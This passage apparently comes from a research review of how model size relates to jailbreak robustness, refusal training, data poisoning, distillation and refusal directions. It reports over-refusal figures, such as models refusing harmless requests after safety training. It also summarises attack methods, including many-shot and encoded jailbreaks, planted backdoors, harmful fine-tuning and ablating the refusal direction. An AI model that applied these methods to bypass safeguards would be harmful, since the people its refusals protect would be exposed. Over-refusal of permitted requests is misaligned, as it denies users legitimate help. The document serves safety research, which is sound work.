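The attacker can also spend more. For Pythia models on the spam task, Howe and colleagues estimated how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time, given how much the defender has spent on adversarial training. On logarithmic axes the relationship is roughly a straight line with slope $s$:

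$$\log(\text{attack compute}) = s \log(\text{defence compute}) + c$$

The slope was below 1 at every size. If it were 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's spending would raise the attacker's costs by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubled their spending would gain an advantage.

The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that continued, attacking a large enough model would take more resources than defending it, but this is an extrapolation from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters.

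### Newer comparisons

Pal's study covers the widest range of sizes, with twelve models from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. Its attacks are fixed jailbreak templates, so nothing adapts to the model under attack. Success fell steeply with size in both families tested:

| Model | Plain requests | With templates | With templates, less unclear replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 39.7% |
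| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 15.3% |

Much of this gap already existed before the attack. In log-odds, about 70% of the difference between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models under attack was also present for plain requests. Across all twelve models, the templates multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by 6 to 18. They seem to affect small models slightly more, but Pal shows that a 1% false-alarm rate in the judge would be enough to explain nearly all of that difference. So for template attacks, size may have little effect on robustness beyond its effect on refusal of plain requests.

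The last column is a worst-case check in which Pal subtracted the share of replies that were neither clear refusals nor clear compliance, assuming the judge had wrongly counted them all as successes. The two smaller Qwen2.5 models are then level, despite a fourteenfold difference in size, and the whole drop occurs between 7 and 72 billion parameters.

The testing conditions also changed above 7 billion parameters. Pal ran the smaller models locally, in compressed form, and the larger ones through commercial services with their own settings and possibly their own filters. Pal acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of size. Running the same model both ways would help separate them.

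Two other models in the study don't fit a simple size trend. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, answered 25.4% of the templated requests, less than half the rate of the similarly sized Llama 3.2 3B. Mixtral 8x7B, with 47 billion parameters, answered 41.0%.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) provides better-controlled evidence, though only for very small models. Average vulnerability to jailbreaks fell from 0.784 at 150 million parameters to 0.703 at 300 million and 0.491 at 1 billion. Models trained in the same way also failed on different jailbreaks, so when a study compares one small model with one large one using a handful of attacks, the gap between them may be partly chance.

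Other recent studies found no steady trend:

- **Middle sizes weakest.** In *JailBound* (2026), which used automatically refined prompts, Qwen2.5 14B was more vulnerable than both the smaller and the larger Qwen2.5 models tested. The same was true of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. Howe and colleagues had found the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to be the most robust they tested, so the type of attack can change the ranking within a family.
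- **Developer before size.** *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports success rates of 30.8% for Llama 3.2 3B, 18.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and 62.0% for Mistral 7B.
- **Opposite trends for one type of attack.** *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found optimised suffixes less effective on larger models. But Pal cites an analysis of DeepSeek's distilled models in which their success rose from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion.

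The larger models in the DeepSeek series look weaker under attack but safer on plain requests, since the larger distillation did better on plain toxic prompts in the audit of 21 open models. This is a good reason to keep robustness and plain refusal separate.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they tested different ranges of model sizes. A trend that is strong below 7 billion parameters, as in Howe and colleagues' chat models, could fade above that size, where *HarmBench* starts. Pal offers this as one reason why the new results differ from *HarmBench*. It can't be the main reason, because the largest fall among Pal's Qwen2.5 models is between 7 and 72 billion parameters, nearly the same range where Mazeika and colleagues saw no trend. The change in hosting or a difference between older and newer model families is a more likely cause.

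Scoring matters less here because rules that require a useful answer could not create the improvements that Pal and Howe and colleagues report. Such rules could hide an improvement with size or create a false decline, like the one on copyright.

Training probably matters more than size. Among classifiers without safety training, larger models weren't reliably harder to attack, and in Ganguli and colleagues' study only the RLHF models improved with size. If larger models learn more from each safety example, resistance to attack should increase with size when developers give models of every size plenty of suitable examples. That trend could disappear when models get little safety training or when the training doesn't cover the attack.

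Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the attacker's ability, at least when the attacker is a language model. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings of an attacking model with a target. The attackers used human strategies such as persuasion and role play, with up to 25 attempts per request. For each target, the log-odds of success changed linearly with the gap between the two models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The success rate was high when the attacker was at least as capable as the target, and fell quickly once the target was more capable.

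If every model in a family is less capable than the attacker, there would therefore be little or no trend with size. The trend would be steep in a family that includes models both less and more capable than the attacker. This also fits most of Ganguli and colleagues' results, since their human attackers were far more capable than any model of 2022 and three of the four versions showed no trend. The capability gap doesn't explain the gain in the RLHF models, so training is the more likely source.

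Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and Llama 3 8B were all much more robust to attacks than expected from their test scores. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to heavy safety tuning, and found that later Llama models had lost the advantage.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports attack success rates of 2.72% for the Claude model Fable 5 and 8.19% for the newer Fable 5.1. This shows that a developer's newer model can be easier to attack, but Anthropic does not publish the models' sizes, so the comparison is not direct evidence about scale.

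### Abilities that safety training never covered

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argue in *Jailbroken* that scale alone will not make models robust to attack. They identify competing objectives as one of two ways safety training fails: an attack sets a model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. They attribute this conflict to the training objectives, which do not change when a model is made larger.

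The second, mismatched generalisation, is more directly related to size. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model learns to handle kinds of input that its safety training never covered. A larger model learns to handle more of them, so the number of unguarded inputs grows unless safety training expands too. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a condition they call safety-capability parity. For instance, a filter can't block a request written in a code it can't read.

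They tested this with encoded text, using 32 harmful requests on GPT-4 and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller and less capable model. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 3% of the encoded requests, and 91% of its replies were unclear because it mostly couldn't follow the encoding. GPT-4 could follow it and gave harmful answers to 34%. A popular role-play jailbreak worked more often on GPT-3.5 Turbo, succeeding on 97% of requests compared with 75% for GPT-4.

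The set of attacks that worked differed between the smaller and larger models. But for every request, at least one attack succeeded on each model, so the larger model was no safer against an attacker who could try them all. The models also differed in their safety training, so size is not the only possible cause of the differences between them.

The argument predicts that larger models will be open to more kinds of attack. Pal and Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success declines with model size, but this doesn't contradict the prediction. Their attacks mostly use ordinary language that even small models can follow, so they don't test whether larger models' new abilities open them to new kinds of attack.

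Attacks that rely on learning from the prompt are a better test. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, studied prompts that contain many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. They measured how unlikely a given harmful reply was after $n$ examples, and found that it followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful reply})] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

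A lower value means the harmful reply is more likely, and a larger $\alpha$ means the attack strengthens faster as the prompt grows. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have a larger $\alpha$, so the attack needed fewer examples to work on them.

Anthropic's research summary *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) suggests that larger models are more vulnerable because they are often better at learning a task from examples in the prompt, which is the skill the attack exploits. Standard safety training made harmful replies less likely at first but did not reduce $\alpha$, so it only delayed the attack.

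Two other results follow the same pattern. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) found that an attack that changes what a word means within the prompt worked better on larger Gemma 3 models and failed on the smallest, which didn't pick up the new meaning. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), which tested document ranking rather than refusal, found that larger models were generally easier to mislead with instructions hidden in the documents, though the trend was irregular in Qwen3.

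The argument is weaker if safety training also generalises further in larger models, and some evidence suggests that it does. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers to resist attack text at the end of a prompt, then tested them with the text placed 90% of the way through. Larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the attack text came at the very start, the protection did not carry over reliably at any size. Better generalisation may reduce how much new safety training a larger model needs, but it did not remove the need in this experiment.

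Safety mechanisms can also operate outside the model. Anthropic had more success against many-example attacks when it classified and modified prompts before they reached the model. In one case, this cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

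## Does the same safety training work at every size?

The same safety training mostly works at every size for plain harmful requests. A few hundred example refusals are enough to make pretrained models of 2 to 72 billion parameters refuse most of the harmful requests in standard tests. But the smallest models sometimes learn less from the same examples, and in one large comparison the bigger models also refused more harmless requests.

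Developers may train each size of a chat model differently, so the fairest test is to give the same examples to pretrained models of different sizes that have had no safety training.

### The same examples at different sizes

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *THINK BEFORE REFUSAL* on 15 pretrained models from seven families. They trained each model on the same kind of data: 1,800 ordinary instructions with answers and 200 harmful requests with refusals. The table shows how the models then handled harmful prompts from the published test set XSTest and harmless prompts from the hardest part of OR-Bench.

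| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 2B, 7B | 10%, 2% | 32%, 36% |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B | 17%, 4% | 29%, 36% |
| Llama 1 | 7B, 13B | 1%, 0% | 52%, 74% |
| Llama 2 | 7B, 13B, 70B | 2%, 2%, 0% | 26%, 47%, 54% |
| Llama 3 | 8B, 70B | 2%, 1% | 57%, 67% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B | 1%, 0% | 47%, 71% |
| Falcon | 7B, 40B | 5%, 1% | 39%, 75% |

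Size made a clear difference on harmful prompts only among the smallest models, with both 2-billion-parameter Gemma models doing worse than the larger Gemma models. Models with 7 billion parameters or more had little room to improve. The true difference in how often models try to comply could be larger, since a classifier may have counted muddled replies from the small models as safe.

More surprisingly, the largest model in every family refused more of the harmless prompts than the smallest, by over 20 percentage points in four of the seven families. The same 200 refusals seem to have pushed the larger models further towards refusing, changing their threshold for refusal more than their ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. On XSTest's own harmless prompts, the increase was smaller, and the largest Falcon model refused slightly fewer than the smallest.

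Si and colleagues also put a short reason, written by GPT-4, before each refusal in the training data. Llama 2 70B then refused 4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, down from 36%. The improvement was bigger in the larger models of most families, and Si and colleagues conclude that larger models make better use of the reasons because they reason better. But those models had usually over-refused more to begin with, so they had more room to improve. On the OR-Bench prompts, the largest model in each family still refused more than the smallest.

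A second study got a different result for over-refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals, and varied how the refusals were written. Their main experiments used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B.

When each refusal consisted of a stock apology and an explanation, these four models answered 1% to 5% of harmful prompts. They also refused 46% to 58% of harmless prompts that sounded risky. Deleting the apology and keeping the explanation cut those mistaken refusals to between 21% and 34%, and the pattern was the same in the small and large models. Kim and Kim argue that a fixed apology teaches a model to react to alarming words such as "kill" instead of to the meaning of the request.

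The change did weaken refusal somewhat in the small models. On the harmful prompts in MaliciousInstruct, the 2- and 3-billion-parameter models trained on explanations alone answered 10% and 7%, compared with 2% and 3% for the two large models. Over-refusal did not rise with size here. In Llama 3.1 it fell from about 60% of the harmless prompts at 8 billion parameters to about half at 70 billion, so the pattern in Si and colleagues' results may be specific to their training recipe or to OR-Bench.

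The safety training recipe matters for the smallest models too. Gemma 2 2B answered 16% of the MaliciousInstruct prompts after Si and colleagues' standard training, but 5% after Kim and Kim's. Refusals made up a tenth of Si and colleagues' training data and a fifth of Kim and Kim's. The teams also used different judges, so the larger share of refusals is only one possible reason for the difference.

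Developers can close the gap for small models, but those models then refuse more harmless prompts. In Si and colleagues' tests, Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 1 chat model answered none of XSTest's harmful prompts, while the version the researchers trained answered 10%. Google's model also refused 52% of the harmless XSTest prompts, twice as many as theirs. The researchers put an instruction to be safe before each question to Google's model, which may explain part of the difference.

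### Why a few hundred examples can be enough

Pretrained models already refuse some harmful requests. Their training text includes many examples of people declining to help, and newer text also includes refusals copied from chatbots. Those chatbot refusals can't be the whole explanation, because the first Llama model was trained on text that predates ChatGPT and also refuses, though often by claiming not to understand or not to know how.

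Kim and Kim got pretrained models to refuse without training them. They began the prompt with an instruction to be helpful and safe, followed by five sample exchanges, three of them refusals. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B then answered at most 4% of the harmful prompts, but they also refused 35% to 52% of the harmless ones. If a few examples in the prompt can get a model to refuse, safety training only has to strengthen an existing behaviour and make it reliable, which should take less data than teaching a new one.

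The change that safety training makes inside the model may also be small. Canale cites research in which removing about 3% of a model's parameters, chosen for their importance to safety, broke its safety training but left its usefulness largely intact. In another study, updating about 1% of the weights more than halved the attack success rate against models without safety training. These results show that changing those weights has a large effect, not that refusal is stored only in them.

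Other work that Canale cites suggests that safety training often changes mainly the first few tokens of a reply. That could be enough to produce a refusal in many cases, since a reply that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal.

Kim and Kim's measurements fit this account. They calculated the entropy of the first token, which is zero when a model always starts the same way and grows as its openings become more varied. On harmful prompts, Llama 3.1 8B had an average entropy of 0.04 when its training refusals began with an apology, and 1.11 when they contained only explanations. Both versions answered 2% of the prompts in AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. Models therefore commonly learn to refuse through a fixed opening, but a model can refuse nearly as often without one.

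Canale lists the findings about sparse and shallow safety training as having no reported trend with model size. These findings help explain why refusal is easy to train into the models studied, but they don't show whether it is equally easy in larger ones.

### Adding a small model's training to a large one

If safety training makes a similar change at every size, it should be possible to take the change from a small model and apply it to a large one. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to do this, called emulated fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, targeted dataset. The method applies the effect of fine-tuning the small model to the large model's output, without changing the large model's weights.

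It needs three models: a large pretrained one, a small pretrained one, and a fine-tuned version of the small one. For each new token, the method works as follows:

1. All three models assign a probability to every possible next token.
2. Dividing the small fine-tuned model's probability by the small pretrained model's gives a ratio for each token. A ratio above 1 means that fine-tuning made the token more likely.
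3. Multiplying the large pretrained model's probabilities by these ratios, then rescaling them to add up to 1, gives the probabilities for the combined model.

For a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, the formula is

$$\pi_{\text{combined}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{large, pretrained}}(y \mid x) \times \frac{\pi_{\text{small, fine-tuned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{small, pretrained}}(y \mid x)}$$

In logarithms, this adds the change that fine-tuning made in the small model to the log-probability from the large one.

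Suppose a model can begin its reply to a harmful request with only "Sorry" or "Sure". Fine-tuning raises the small model's probability of "Sorry" from 10% to 90%, a ratio of 9, and lowers its probability of "Sure" from 90% to 10%, a ratio of 1/9. The large pretrained model gives "Sorry" 20% and "Sure" 80%. Multiplying these probabilities by the small model's ratios gives 1.8 and about 0.09. After rescaling so that they sum to 1, the combined model starts with "Sorry" about 95% of the time.

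The formula comes from treating fine-tuning as a search for replies that earn a high reward without straying too far from the pretrained model. The best solution multiplies each reply's pretrained probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The ratio of fine-tuned to pretrained probabilities therefore reflects the reward, and it can be combined with a pretrained model of another size.

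Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon models with 7 billion to 180 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated the replies for helpfulness and factual accuracy. Combining large-scale pretraining with small-scale fine-tuning mainly improved accuracy, and captured nearly 70% of the gain from using the large fine-tuned model. The reverse combination mainly improved helpfulness. So the effect of fine-tuning depends somewhat on the size of the model being fine-tuned.

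Researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B, one only to be helpful and one only to be harmless, then combined the changes fine-tuning had made to each copy's token probabilities in different proportions. Giving the harmless copy more weight led to fewer harmful replies but also made replies less helpful. When they applied the same mixtures to the pretrained 70-billion-parameter model, without fine-tuning it, replies could be more helpful for the same share of harmful ones.

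This is good evidence that a small model's safety training can work on top of a much larger pretrained model. It is weaker evidence that models of the two sizes would learn the same thing from that training, since the comparison did not include a 70-billion-parameter model trained directly to be harmless. Another limitation is that GPT-4 rated how harmful the replies were, not whether they were refusals.

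### How the effort grows

Safety training can work at every size but have worse side effects at some sizes than at others, such as lost ability. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of several sizes to be both helpful and harmless, then tested them on general knowledge, reading and common sense. The smaller models did considerably worse on these tests after RLHF, a loss known as an alignment tax.

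At 13 and 52 billion parameters, the training no longer made the models less capable. They did better than before on prompts without worked examples, and about the same on prompts with them. Bai and colleagues warn that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. Larger versions of the scoring models that supplied the rewards were also better at judging helpfulness and harmlessness at once. The training covered much more than refusal, so its effects on ability can't all be attributed to learning to refuse.

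The training itself also takes effort, which Canale's effort law, $B(N) = aN^{\alpha}$, relates to model size. To estimate the exponent, Canale trained seven pretrained Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with the same corrective recipe. Each run trained a small set of added parameters and kept the model's own weights fixed. A run counted as a success if the model met the target and stayed within two points of its original MMLU score.

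The pilot did not measure refusal. It measured:

- **truthfulness**, as the rate of choosing false answers;
- **stated dispositions**, such as saying that it wants power or wealth;
- **sycophancy**, or agreeing with whatever view the user states;
- **a planted backdoor**, a hidden response to a particular trigger.

Canale explored jailbreaks during development but dropped them before registering the study. For the first three behaviours, the training compute grew as follows:

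| Behaviour | Exponent (95% interval) | Compute at 72B relative to 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | −0.05 (−0.39 to 0.22) | 0.8 times |
| Stated dispositions | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.60) | 11 times |
| Sycophancy | 0.83 (0.62 to 1.05) | 62 times |

The sycophancy figure includes two extra runs that Canale added at 72 billion parameters after one run there gave an odd result. For stated dispositions, the last column comes from

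$$\left(\frac{72}{0.5}\right)^{0.48} = 144^{0.48} \approx 11$$

The largest model needed 11 times as much total compute as the smaller one, rather than the 144 times it would have needed if compute had grown in proportion to size. Each training example takes about 144 times as much compute in the largest model, so it needed only about one thirteenth as many examples.

However, a single exponent hides differences between model sizes. The smallest model lost too much general ability during the correction, and met its target in only one of six runs on truthfulness and dispositions. This resembles the alignment tax that Bai and colleagues found, and it makes the larger models look easier to correct by comparison. The slope for dispositions also got steeper with size. Canale's exploratory estimate at 72 billion parameters is 0.99, close to proportional growth, but the interval is wide (0.63 to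 1.33). Extending the 0.48 exponent to models far above 72 billion parameters would therefore be risky.

Much of the truthfulness result comes from the largest model starting close to the 10% target. Before any correction, it chose false answers 12% of the time, compared with 53% for the smallest. When Canale instead set each model's target at half its own initial error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, from 0.09 measured in a comparable way. A refusal study could face the same problem, because pretrained models may also start with different refusal rates.

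A behaviour can also be more common in large models without being harder to correct. Before training, agreement with the user rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, but the number of examples needed to correct it did not clearly increase with model size. So even if larger pretrained models were more willing to answer harmful requests, they would not necessarily need more refusal training.

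In the backdoor test, the result depended heavily on whether the safety training examples included the trigger. When half the training prompts contained it, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at all five sizes tested, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. When none did, the backdoor remained after 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. Canale had placed the backdoor in a part of the model that the safety training couldn't edit, so the test may exaggerate how persistent it is.

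The effort law describes how much data a model needs to reach a fixed outcome. Si and colleagues instead measured the outcome of training on a fixed amount of data, so their results give only a rough hint of how the law applies to refusal. After training on 200 refusals, every model with at least 7 billion parameters answered at most 5% of XSTest's harmful prompts, while the two smaller models answered more. This suggests that larger models need fewer examples to reach that 5% target. But if the target also limits over-refusal on OR-Bench, several large models miss it and smaller models from the same families come closer. The exponent for refusal could therefore depend heavily on where that limit is set.

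### Harmful examples also work faster

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) found that larger models generally pick up harmful behaviour more quickly, as we would expect if they learn more from each example. The researchers took 24 safety-trained models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and trained each on harmless text mixed with up to 2% harmful material.

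They then scored the models' replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how specific, convincing and free of refusal they were, and subtracted each model's score before the training. Their regression compares models within a series:

$$\text{increase in score} = \alpha_s + \beta \log N$$

Here $\alpha_s$ gives each series its own starting level, and the regression also adjusts for the share of harmful data. After five passes through the data, $\beta$ was 0.063 (p = 0.001). If the logarithm is natural, a tenfold increase in size adds about 0.15 to the score.

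An older experiment had a similar result. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that bad training data made a 3-billion-parameter model misclassify texts more than twice as often as a 770-million-parameter one, and that larger models needed fewer training steps to reach the same error rate. The task was classification, though, so the experiment didn't test whether bad data undoes refusals.

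Bowen and colleagues suggest two explanations. Larger models may learn faster from any data, or safety training may be easier to remove from them. Their experiments weren't designed to separate the two, but larger models also learned a political bias faster from slanted articles ($\beta$ = 0.040, p = 0.022). This favours the first explanation, because that task doesn't involve removing refusal. A third test, with a backdoor in code, showed a trend in the same direction, but it wasn't statistically significant.

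The scoring may partly explain the trend in harmful answers, because it measures how useful a reply is as well as whether the model was willing to give it. The result for political bias suggests that scoring doesn't explain the whole trend, since a slanted opinion takes less skill to write than detailed instructions.

Gemma 2 was the exception, with larger models learning less from the harmful data. Bowen and colleagues put the probability that this reverse trend is real at 96% and suggest distillation as a possible cause. They also note that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the small model may be unusually vulnerable and the larger ones ordinary. The pretrained version of that small model also answered more harmful prompts than any other model in Si and colleagues' comparison.

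Together with the safety-training results, this means that large models may need fewer examples than small ones both to learn refusal and to lose it. A developer who lets customers fine-tune a large model can't assume that its size will protect its safeguards.

### Does refusal survive distillation?

Many small models, including the smaller Qwen3 models, learn partly from a larger one. Whether they inherit its refusals depends on what they train on. A small model can train on text the larger model wrote, or it can learn to match the probabilities the larger model assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information.

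*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) compared students trained on a teacher's text with students trained on its output probabilities. The teachers almost always refused when a hidden trigger appeared. Students trained on the text picked up little of this behaviour, while students trained on the probabilities could pick up much more. Both groups picked up knowledge relevant to benchmarks. Ordinary refusal is less unusual than a response to a secret trigger, but the result suggests that a student may miss refusals that seldom appear in its training text.

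Student models can also lose refusals they already had. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used harmless instructions to distill larger models into safety-trained models with 2 to 3 billion parameters from the same developers. When the training data used the models' normal chat format, attack success on HarmBench rose from 12.2% to 39.8% for Llama 3.2 3B, from 11.6% to 19.6% for Gemma 2 2B and from 17.7% to 30.8% for Qwen2.5 3B.

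The teacher was probably only part of the cause, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same data without a teacher also raised the rate, to 31.9% for Qwen and 22.5% for Llama. Leaving out the chat format's special markers during distillation protected Qwen almost completely (17.8%), but Llama still reached 29.8%. A small model's refusals can therefore weaken during later training unrelated to safety, even when a safety-trained model supplies the answers.

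Distillation designed for safety can do better. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher was a model steered so strongly towards refusal that it turned down nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. Its students learned from its refusals without becoming over-cautious about those instructions.

Safety data from another model can also have side effects. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation gained 25.3% in safety from data written by Qwen3 8B, but became worse at reasoning. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that models distilled from reasoning models leaked less private information than ordinary chat models, but produced more stereotypes and refused far too many harmless questions about ethics.

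Even when refusal carries over, it may be fragile. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined a DeepSeek distillation with 8 billion parameters, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. On some prompts, the first sentence of that reasoning decided whether the model would refuse. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision developed more gradually, possibly because distilled models learn to imitate how careful reasoning looks without learning everything it does. However, the two models also differ in size and developer.

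None of these experiments distilled one safety-trained teacher into students of many sizes. The closest comparison is in the audit of 21 open models, where the larger of two DeepSeek distillations gave about half as many unsafe answers as the smaller one. The larger student may have learned more from the teacher or kept more caution from the model it was built on. Testing both students before and after distillation would help distinguish these explanations.

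## Do small and large models represent refusal in the same way?

Small and large models represent refusal in largely the same way at the level of a single direction. Researchers have found refusal directions in chat models from 1 to 72 billion parameters. A direction from a 1-billion-parameter model can make a 70-billion-parameter model refuse harmless requests about as often as the larger model's own direction does. The similarity is in how the models separate harmful requests from harmless ones; the components that turn this separation into a refusal are in different places in different models.

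### Finding a refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues looked for the direction by comparing averages. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its residual stream at every layer, just after the end of the instruction, where the model is about to begin its reply. They then averaged the activations for each group and subtracted:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

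Averaging mostly cancels out whatever varies from one instruction to the next, such as topic, and leaves the difference between the two groups. This technique is called difference-in-means.

Chat models have dozens of layers and several formatting tokens after each instruction, so the subtraction yields many candidate vectors per model. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on a separate set of instructions and kept the one that did most to stop refusals when erased and to cause them when added, while changing little else. Because they chose the vector for its effect on refusal, it may not be the one that best separates harmful from harmless instructions.

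To erase a direction, they used directional ablation. Let $\hat{r}$ be the vector $r$ scaled to length 1. For an activation $x$, the product $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ is a single number that measures how far $x$ extends along the direction. Subtracting that much of $\hat{r}$ leaves nothing along it:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

Suppose that a residual stream had only two dimensions, with an average harmful activation of (4, 6) and an average harmless one of (1, 2). The difference $r$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat{r}$ is (0.6, 0.8). If a harmful request has the activation (5, 5), then

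$$\hat{r}^{\top}x = 0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 5 = 7$$

$$x' = (5, 5) - 7 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$$

A harmless request at (2, 1) has a component of only 2 along the refusal direction, and ablation moves it to (0.8, −0.6) as well. The two requests differed only along that direction, so removing it makes them identical. In a real model they would still differ in many other dimensions, so the model can still distinguish their topics.

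Steering does the reverse by adding $r$ to the harmless request, which gives (2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5), the harmful request's original position. Arditi and colleagues added the vector at a single layer but ablated it at every layer, so that no later layer could write it back.

### The result in 13 chat models

The 13 models came from five families: Qwen (1.8, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters), Yi (6 and 34), Gemma (2 and 7), Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70) and Llama 3 (8 and 70). Both interventions worked in every model. Ablating the direction reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers, and adding it caused refusals of harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous.

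For two model families, Arditi and colleagues also measured the attack success rate on 159 HarmBench requests after removing the direction, both with and without each model's default system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation).

| Model | With system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
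| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With the system prompt, the larger Llama 2 models seem to depend less on the direction. Without it, the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models depend on it equally, and Qwen shows no trend with size either way. Llama 2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that its content doesn't fully explain the gap between the families. Llama 2 may follow system prompts more closely than Qwen does.

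Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof. They had no access to proprietary models and warn that the result may not hold for larger models. They also doubt that their method of extracting the direction is the best one, and they leave open whether the direction represents a decision to refuse or something else, such as "harm" or "danger".

Later work found at least one exception. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning before answering. Ablating a direction measured at the end of the prompt turned only 4% of refusals into coherent answers, and ablating one measured at the end of the reasoning turned none. Ablating a third, averaged over the reasoning, removed 88% of refusals but left the model writing nonsense. Size can't be the main reason, because Arditi and colleagues' method worked on several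 larger models. Other researchers describe refusal as a cone of several directions, which would also make ablating a single one insufficient.

### Carrying a direction from one model to another

Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction separately in each model they tested, which doesn't show that the directions correspond across models. The directions usually can't be compared directly because the models' residual streams differ in size.

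A way around this is to fit a map from one model's activations to another's. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) used such maps to transfer refusal steering between models of up to 3 billion parameters.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, extended the test to 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each pair of models, a source and a target, they took these steps:

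1. They ran the same prompts through both models and recorded the activations.
2. They fitted a linear map that predicts the target's activations from the source's. The fitting method, ridge regression, penalises large weights.
3. They found the source's refusal direction by difference-in-means and passed it through the map.
4. They added the result to the target's activations and counted how many of 64 harmless requests the target refused.

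They compared this carried direction with the target's own. Their measure, recovery, is the share of the target's own steering effect that the carried direction reproduces:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{own}} - E_0}$$

Each $E$ is a refusal rate on harmless requests, and $E_0$ is the rate without steering. If a model refuses 2% of harmless requests without steering, 72% with its own direction and 37% with a carried direction, recovery is (37 − 2)/(72 − 2), or 50%.

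Recovery depended heavily on which prompts they used to fit the map:

| Direction added to the target | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Carried, map fitted on school maths problems | 2% |
| Carried, map fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% |
| Carried, with 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts added to those questions | 102% |
| Random direction from the source, carried by the ordinary-question map | 0% |
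| Random direction in the target | 1% |

The low figures for random directions matter because a strong enough push in any direction might have disrupted a model's replies. Armstrong and colleagues got the 102% by comparing carried directions with a model's own at one strength per target. Recovery was 95% over the full range of strengths, with many more harmful and harmless prompts in the map, so the 102% doesn't mean that carried directions are better.

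In one example, Llama 3.1 70B was asked to name three jobs related to computer programming while being steered with a direction from Qwen2.5 7B. With the map built from ordinary questions, it answered normally. Adding harmful and harmless prompts to the map made it say it couldn't help, in the same words it used when steered with its own direction.

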